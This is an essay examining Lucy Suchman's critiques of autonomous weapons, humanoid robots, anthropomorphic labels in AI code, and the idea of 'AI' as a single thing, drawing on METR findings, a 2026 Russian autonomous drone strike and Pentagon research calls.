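Other opponents, of whom the American roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best known, argue that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier. Real soldiers are often frightened, exhausted or angry. At a checkpoint they may fire at a car that fails to slow down because it could contain a bomb. A robot could wait for better evidence, since its owners would lose only a machine if the car did explode. This is a serious argument because the robot wouldn't need to be any better than a soldier at recognizing a bomber.

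The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) disputes the claim that autonomous weapons would reduce civilian deaths, on the grounds that their speed and scale create a high risk of mass destruction. It cites war games by the think tank RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Those are good reasons to fear the weapons, but they don't answer the point about the checkpoint, because robots could be more careful than soldiers in each encounter and still help to start a war.

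A better reply is that a remotely controlled robot has the same advantage, because its operator is safe and can wait too. Safety also doesn't guarantee good judgement. The drone crew who helped to misidentify the Afghans in Uruzgan were in no danger themselves. Software does have an edge when it comes to tiredness and haste, since it doesn't get tired of looking at images. But this is mainly an argument for using software to check people's decisions. It would justify removing the people only if software alone made fewer grave mistakes than people and software made together.

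### Do goals still have to be specifiable?

In 2018 Suchman and UNIDIR agreed that all AI was narrow. That is no longer true. General-purpose models now handle many kinds of work, and as "agents" they carry out long tasks with little supervision. If AI's narrowness had been the only flaw in UNIDIR's argument, progress since then would have mostly fixed it.

Her point about goals has lasted better. The most useful evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long they take people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers.

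METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. On the design task, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR has only a few judgement tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

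An earlier METR finding is more relevant to war. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling adversaries.

Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and developers reward it for success. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and the method has produced much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. It works best when a computer can recognize success automatically. The pattern Suchman saw in Go has therefore persisted in far more capable systems.

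Her claim that a machine's goal had to be "computationally specifiable" needs restating, because a current model can work towards a goal stated in ordinary language, such as designing a useful test, even though nobody has a formula for usefulness. It now matters more that someone can check the result. Otherwise, developers have little to train the model on and can't say how often it fails.

Only part of a targeting decision can be checked. A camera can show that a missile hit a truck, but we may never learn whether the driver was a fighter, especially since the attack kills the person best able to explain. METR's results are only an analogy here, because they concern AI research, not weapons. They also suggest that AI's judgement is improving, so an argument against autonomous weapons that relies on the limits of AI may weaken with time. Suchman's argument about responsibility would not,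 because nobody can put even a very capable weapon on trial.

### The Zaporizhzhia drone

Armies have started to use autonomous weapons without waiting for software that can make such judgements. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukraine had documented no earlier civilian deaths from a drone with this kind of targeting system.

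Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, explains why Ukrainian experts thought the drone was autonomous. It had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting. It carried an Nvidia minicomputer of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians hadn't encrypted the computer, so the experts could examine the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that showed which kinds of target it could recognize. All this comes from the Ukrainian side. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

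Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that Nvidia doesn't sell the computer in Russia but that buyers can get it through resale markets. UNIDIR anticipated something like this in a 2018 primer, which said that running a trained network takes far less computing power than training one, so many more groups would be able to use AI than create it. On this point the primer anticipated 2026 better than Suchman's post, which focused on what AI could not do.

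The experts believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, where the drone itself picks the final target, perhaps a propane tank. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that this one hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering shrapnel. If the experts are right, the drone was looking for a container of a certain shape and the people nearby played no part in its choice, so the deaths don't seem to be a case of software mistaking civilians for soldiers.

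Engineers can specify a propane tank as a goal without solving the problem of distinction, which fits Suchman's argument. But her argument shows only that software cannot do what the law requires, and an army could still choose to use software that falls short. A remote operator might have seen the people and turned the drone away, or might have aimed at the same tank.

The case also shows why definitions matter. A Russian official could say that a human selected the gas station and that the drone only chose where to hit it. Both armies already widely use drones that lock on to a target after an operator has chosen it. A ban would have to distinguish these from autonomous drones, which may look much the same. Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, though there were no reports of deaths from those tests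 as of August. In 2015 Suchman urged early action, citing "irreversibility", the tendency of technical projects to become harder to undo as they gather money, political support and infrastructure.

Diplomacy has been much slower. CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. After hopes of a breakthrough in 2022 failed, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva described those principles as still the only international agreement on the subject. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) reported that most members wanted a binding treaty but had taken no concrete steps towards one. The Future of Life Institute blames the CCW's consensus rule, which allows a few states to block the rest. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (February 2026), lawyers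 were still debating whether existing law already regulates these weapons, whether algorithms can reliably distinguish lawful targets, and who is responsible when software mediates the use of force. Suchman raised the last two questions in 2015.

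## Why does Suchman object to human-like robots and to treating AI as one thing?

Suchman had for years studied machines made in the image of a person, like those in the *Terminator 3* pictures that accompanied news of the 2015 open letter. In a 2013 talk in Toronto, *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* (Suchman, 2016), she said that much of her work in and since her 2007 book had been about these machines. She approaches them through figuration, asking what a lifelike presentation leads people to overlook.

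### Mertz and the robot orangutan

Mertz was a "sociable" robot, built to hold people's attention and talk with them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put it in the lobby of their computer science building for a week, where a group of passers-by filmed their meeting with it on a phone and posted the clip on YouTube. Suchman analysed the clip in *Subject objects* (2011), along with encounters involving two other robots, Kismet and Robota. She liked the clip because nobody had arranged the meeting, whereas roboticists usually arrange demonstrations to show what works.

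The researchers were interested in how accurately Mertz recognized faces and picked up words, and their graphs showed none of the imitation and laughter that Suchman saw among the visitors. To get a response, visitors turned themselves into what she calls "cartoonish" versions of a conversation partner. Then they would break off, laugh, and puzzle over the robot together as an object. Meanwhile, Mertz's software converted scraps of sound and movement into signals and produced more or less sensible replies.

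The copier at PARC had also detected only fragments of what people did, and its users had to make sense of the rest. But they wanted copies, so a misunderstanding got in their way, whereas the visitors at MIT could enjoy it. Mertz seemed sociable largely because the visitors were sociable towards it. One clip can't show how people usually treat robots, especially since people who post a video have probably had a good time. But it counts against the cruder worry that lifelike robots fool people, since these visitors dropped the pretence whenever they liked.

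Suchman compares the humanoid robot to a model organism, such as the laboratory mouse, which biologists study as a stand-in for other creatures. Both depend on a great deal of human work. Breeders try to make laboratory mice interchangeable, while roboticists present each robot as an individual, which makes it easy to forget the people who built it and keep it running. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) gives a commercial example of workers being forgotten in this way. Amazon's "just walk out" shops seemed to charge customers automatically but relied on workers in India.

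The roboticist Steve Grand wanted the robot orangutan, which he called Lucy, to be an artificial life form with a mind of its own. In *Robot Visions*, Castaneda and Suchman (2014) interpret the project using Donna Haraway's *Primate Visions*, a history of the science of apes and monkeys. Haraway had noticed that children, computer programs and apes all appear in scientific writing as "almost minds", and she asked who or what has "fully human status". Grand's robot was a model of an animal's mind and, he hoped, eventually of a human one.

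To call something almost human, people need some idea of what a complete human is. Roboticists will tend to choose abilities they can build and test, such as recognizing a face, and anyone who ranks robots by those abilities may start to think of people as bundles of them. Somebody also has to decide who counts as fully human, at the top of the ranking. In the Toronto talk, Suchman showed a *New York Times* caption from 2010 about armed robots "helping to keep humans away from danger". The word "humans" there evidently didn't include the people the robots were aimed at.

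Castaneda and Suchman end by imagining what else robots might be if people stopped treating them as a "proxy for becoming human". They are not against machines. Suchman's talk includes an admiring account of Andrea, a civil engineer she filmed in the 1990s, who was designing a road interchange for a new bridge near San Francisco. Andrea had walked around the site and attended community meetings, but her workstation let her do things with the design that this experience did not, without anyone having to pretend that the software was a colleague.

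Engineers have a good practical reason to give a robot legs and hands, because stairs, shelves and tools fit human bodies. But that doesn't explain why so many robots have names and personalities.

### Guilt as a number

Programmers can also make a machine seem human by the names they give to parts of its code. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (Sharkey and Suchman, 2013) takes the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from Drew McDermott, a professor of AI at Yale. (Noel Sharkey is a British roboticist and a prominent opponent of autonomous weapons.) A mnemonic is a label that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for. McDermott thought that colleagues who labelled code "UNDERSTAND" were naming what they hoped it would do, and would mislead other people and above all themselves. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still argue as easily that the program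 understood anything.

Their main example comes from Ronald Arkin, who argues that robots could behave more humanely than soldiers. Arkin proposed giving a robot an "affective function" such as guilt, which he represented as a single number. The number goes up with each ethical violation, and the robot relies on people to tell it that one has occurred. The rule is:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = 0

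The robot stops firing once its "guilt" exceeds a set maximum. Sharkey and Suchman compare this to a thermostat that cuts off the heat at a certain temperature. They point out that a neutral name such as "weapons disabler" would have none of the associations of "guilt", and they worry that politicians and commanders will believe robots have moral feelings.

Arkin's mechanism might still be worth having if we call it a weapons disabler, since it doesn't need to feel guilt to be useful, just as a thermostat doesn't need to feel warm. But the plain name makes its weaknesses easier to see. If each violation adds 1 and the maximum is 3, the robot will go on firing until somebody has reported a fourth violation, and in a place like Waziristan there may be nobody to report the first. A soldier who feels guilty can also work out what was wrong with an act and avoid a different act that would be wrong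 for the same reason, but Arkin's number contains no information about what went wrong.

Brookings' *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems* gives a more everyday example. A manager asks for a robot that can see an apple and pick it up, and engineers build one that detects red pixels in a rough circle. The robot then reaches for a hot-air balloon printed on a shirt. This would surprise the manager, but not anyone who had read how the robot detects apples.

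Some of today's systems do better on McDermott's test. If someone renamed a general-purpose language model "G0034", it would still write programs, and anyone could check that they run, so "writes software" is a fair description of it. The test is still good because it requires people to point to what the system does, and Arkin's guilt still fails it.

### "AI" as one thing

According to Bender, the name "artificial intelligence" was wishful from the start. John McCarthy coined it for a funding proposal he wrote with three colleagues for a 1956 summer project. They needed a label that would cover topics as varied as programming languages and neural networks, appeal to a funder, and distance them from a rival field, cybernetics.

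In a 2023 paper, *The Uncontroversial "Thingness" of AI*, Suchman argues that people debate whether AI is good or dangerous while taking for granted that it is one thing. Even critics reinforce this assumption when they warn that "AI" will take jobs or kill civilians, because they treat it as a single agent and leave out the particular techniques, data, workers and owners. Scholars are still discussing the idea. *Attending to 'Computational Universalism'* (2026), a research note in *Social Studies of Science*, responds to Lee and Ribes's discussion of "computational universalism" and considers it alongside Suchman's account. In *Creating certainty where there is none* (2025), Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat similarly treat AI as a political concept that commentators use to mobilize people.

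Coverage of the Minab strike is a later example. One headline reported that the Pentagon blamed an "AI system", and another that humans, not AI, were to blame. Both treated AI as something that could be blamed. More specific questions were more useful, such as who was supposed to update the target database, who ignored the software's warnings, and who cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians.

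Suchman had already made much of this argument in an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*. She recalled a press conference at which Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, struggled to define AI although he expected it to be everywhere in the Defense Department. Asked for examples, he mentioned the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. Suchman said those systems work because customers constantly supply new data in a convenient form, and because a bad recommendation harms nobody. Neither is true of targeting, but calling both "AI" makes the success of recommendation systems seem like evidence that targeting systems will work too.

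She also told Hendrix that "really AI is data analytics". This is less convincing, because it replaces one catch-all term with another and would have been a poor guide to what the next five years of research produced.

### The National Security Commission

The interview was about the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise the President and Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The report ran to about 750 pages. Suchman had written a critique for the AI Now Institute, a research group she advises, listing six premises that the commissioners never examined:

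- National security comes from military dominance, which comes from dominance in AI.
- The commission was independent and free of conflicts of interest.
- AI is a coherent field of technology.
- The United States is in an AI arms race with China.
- The remedy for AI's weaknesses is more investment.
- Autonomous weapons are inevitable.

On the second premise, she pointed out that the commission's members included current and former managers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and people from universities with large Defense Department grants. Schmidt had called them "a representative team of America". Their interests are a reason to check the report's claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false. A commission without anyone from the industry would also have had trouble understanding its subject.

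On China, Suchman argues that talk of an arms race helps to create one by making spending look necessary. She adds that American defence spending equalled that of the next ten countries combined. But total defence spending doesn't measure who is ahead in AI, and a race that talk helped to create can still be real. If China will build these systems whatever Americans call the situation, changing the vocabulary won't help.

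Suchman is more persuasive about speed. The commission warned that AI would cut the time for military decisions from minutes to seconds, and concluded that the United States needed more AI to keep up. She would conclude instead that governments should agree to slow down. Such an agreement would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone cost a few hundred dollars, and an army could add or remove software like the drone's in an afternoon.

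### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

A larger study is relevant to the fifth premise, that AI's weaknesses call for more investment. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined the Defense Department's calls for grant applications from academics. They started with 46,175 documents from a public government database, narrowed these to the 9,292 that came from the Department, and then kept only the PDFs, which left 7,187 from late 2007 to late 2023.

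Nobody could read all of these closely, so they used software to find the interesting ones. They built a search engine for the collection and grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, which revealed programmes that the Department repeats each year with a new date. They also sorted passages into 40 topics by which words tended to occur together. The conclusions come from reading the selected documents, not from counting.

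Widder and his co-authors first argue that the word "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room", because it lets them avoid thinking about what the funder wants. Basic research supposedly has no particular application, and many academics will accept military money for it but not for weapons. But the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" ideas and required them to be "related to long-term national security needs". In a call addressed to historically Black colleges, the Army Research Office suggested that research on laser sensing could help with "field artillery targeting".

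Published mathematical results are available to everyone, including hospitals, whoever paid for them. But if applicants know that relevance to the military improves their chances, the money still affects which questions they ask. Carnegie Mellon University, where Gururaja was a doctoral student, gets 42% of its research funding from the Department. The paper's acknowledgements thank the university for its "enthusiastic institutional support for the military" and disclose that Gururaja had military funding himself.

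The second finding is a formula they call the "one small problem" caveat, in which officials praise a method, admit that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and ask for research to close the gap. In a 2021 call, officials praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning at games like chess and Go, but doubted whether it applied to "problems of practical interest". The Pentagon treated this doubt as a reason to fund more research, whereas Suchman, who raised nearly the same doubt about the UNIDIR primer, took it as a reason to stop and think.

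The formula doesn't show bad faith by itself. Every call for research describes a problem that money might solve, and a cancer charity's call would fit the same pattern. The formula becomes suspicious when the promised success never comes, or when the evidence of progress is poor. The study has some examples of poor evidence, including a 2020 call that cited the "success of autonomous cars on US roads" when such cars were still in limited trials.

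In other cases, the officials may have learned something. In 2018 they complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, and several calls barred applicants from using it. From about 2020 they treated it as inevitable. Widder and his co-authors think deep learning was rehabilitated without clear military successes to justify it. But it did improve enormously, and the officials who backed it now look wiser than those who banned it.

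The last part of the study covers calls for battlefield research from DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for ambitious research. In 2010 DARPA wanted a "smart camera" that could recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and predict what would happen next. One of its examples was a boy carrying an object who walks up to a soldier and can be expected to hand it over. In a real war, according to the study, the soldier might shoot him. In 2020 DARPA asked for software to estimate the emotions of someone wearing a head-mounted camera, which doesn't film the wearer's face. A 2021 programme on machines that adjust to unexpected events was titled "Learning Introspective Control", the kind of name McDermott criticized.

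These calls show what officials hoped for. The study recommends following the grants to find out the results, but doesn't do so itself. It also uses selected examples, so it can't establish how common the "one small problem" formula is across the 7,187 documents.

### General-purpose models and better robots

The most serious objection to Suchman's view of AI is that the technology has become more like one thing. When she criticized UNIDIR in 2018, a Go program and a film recommender had little in common beyond the label. Bender still makes a similar argument, listing protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots and maintaining that "these are all separate systems" and "all purpose-built". That is true of many products, including the target-recognition software in a cheap drone. But it is wrong about the leading language models, since a single trained model now translates, writes software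 and proves theorems.

Engineers have even used language models to direct robots, which nobody would have expected of a purpose-built text generator.

The robots have improved too, and carmakers have tried out humanoids in their factories. Mertz, by contrast, relied on its visitors to do most of the work. But a production line is more like Go than war, because the parts are known and it's easy to check whether each one is in the right box. Even there, small error rates add up. If a robot packed 98% of its parts correctly and handled 1,000 in a shift, somebody would have to fix 20 mistakes.

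This progress weakens Suchman's claims about what machines can't do. In 2021 she said there was "no evidence" that a machine could perceive, decide and act faster and more accurately than a person in a complex environment. She was talking about weapons, for which there is still little evidence, but it would no longer be safe to say this of machines in general. She also relied on many AI researchers' doubts that machines would ever surpass human abilities, and that argument fails if the researchers change their minds. Her claim about hidden labour could also weaken if robots come to need fewer people to label their data and correct their mistakes.

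As with autonomous weapons, Suchman's questions about responsibility still apply as the machines improve, and general-purpose models arguably make them more pressing. When one company's model does a hundred jobs, that company's mistakes and its choices about data and training affect all of them. Critics who want to name the responsible people, as Suchman recommends, can now start with fewer firms.

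Better machines can also make it harder to assign blame fairly. Bender cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the person nearest an automated system, such as a self-driving car's safety driver, absorbs the blame to protect the organization that built it. As the system improves, that person has less to do and less practice at stepping in, but may still take the blame for the rare disaster.

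Bender's best example is Diella, a chatbot that the Albanian government built to help citizens use public services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would become a cabinet minister and decide who won public contracts, to prevent corruption. Bender argues that either awarding contracts is mechanical and a computer can do it, or it requires judgement and elected politicians are shirking their duty. She leaves out a third possibility, that a future Diella might assess bids better than an honest minister would. Even then, Albanians who disliked its decisions could not vote it out of office, though they could vote out Rama if he still accepted responsibility for them.
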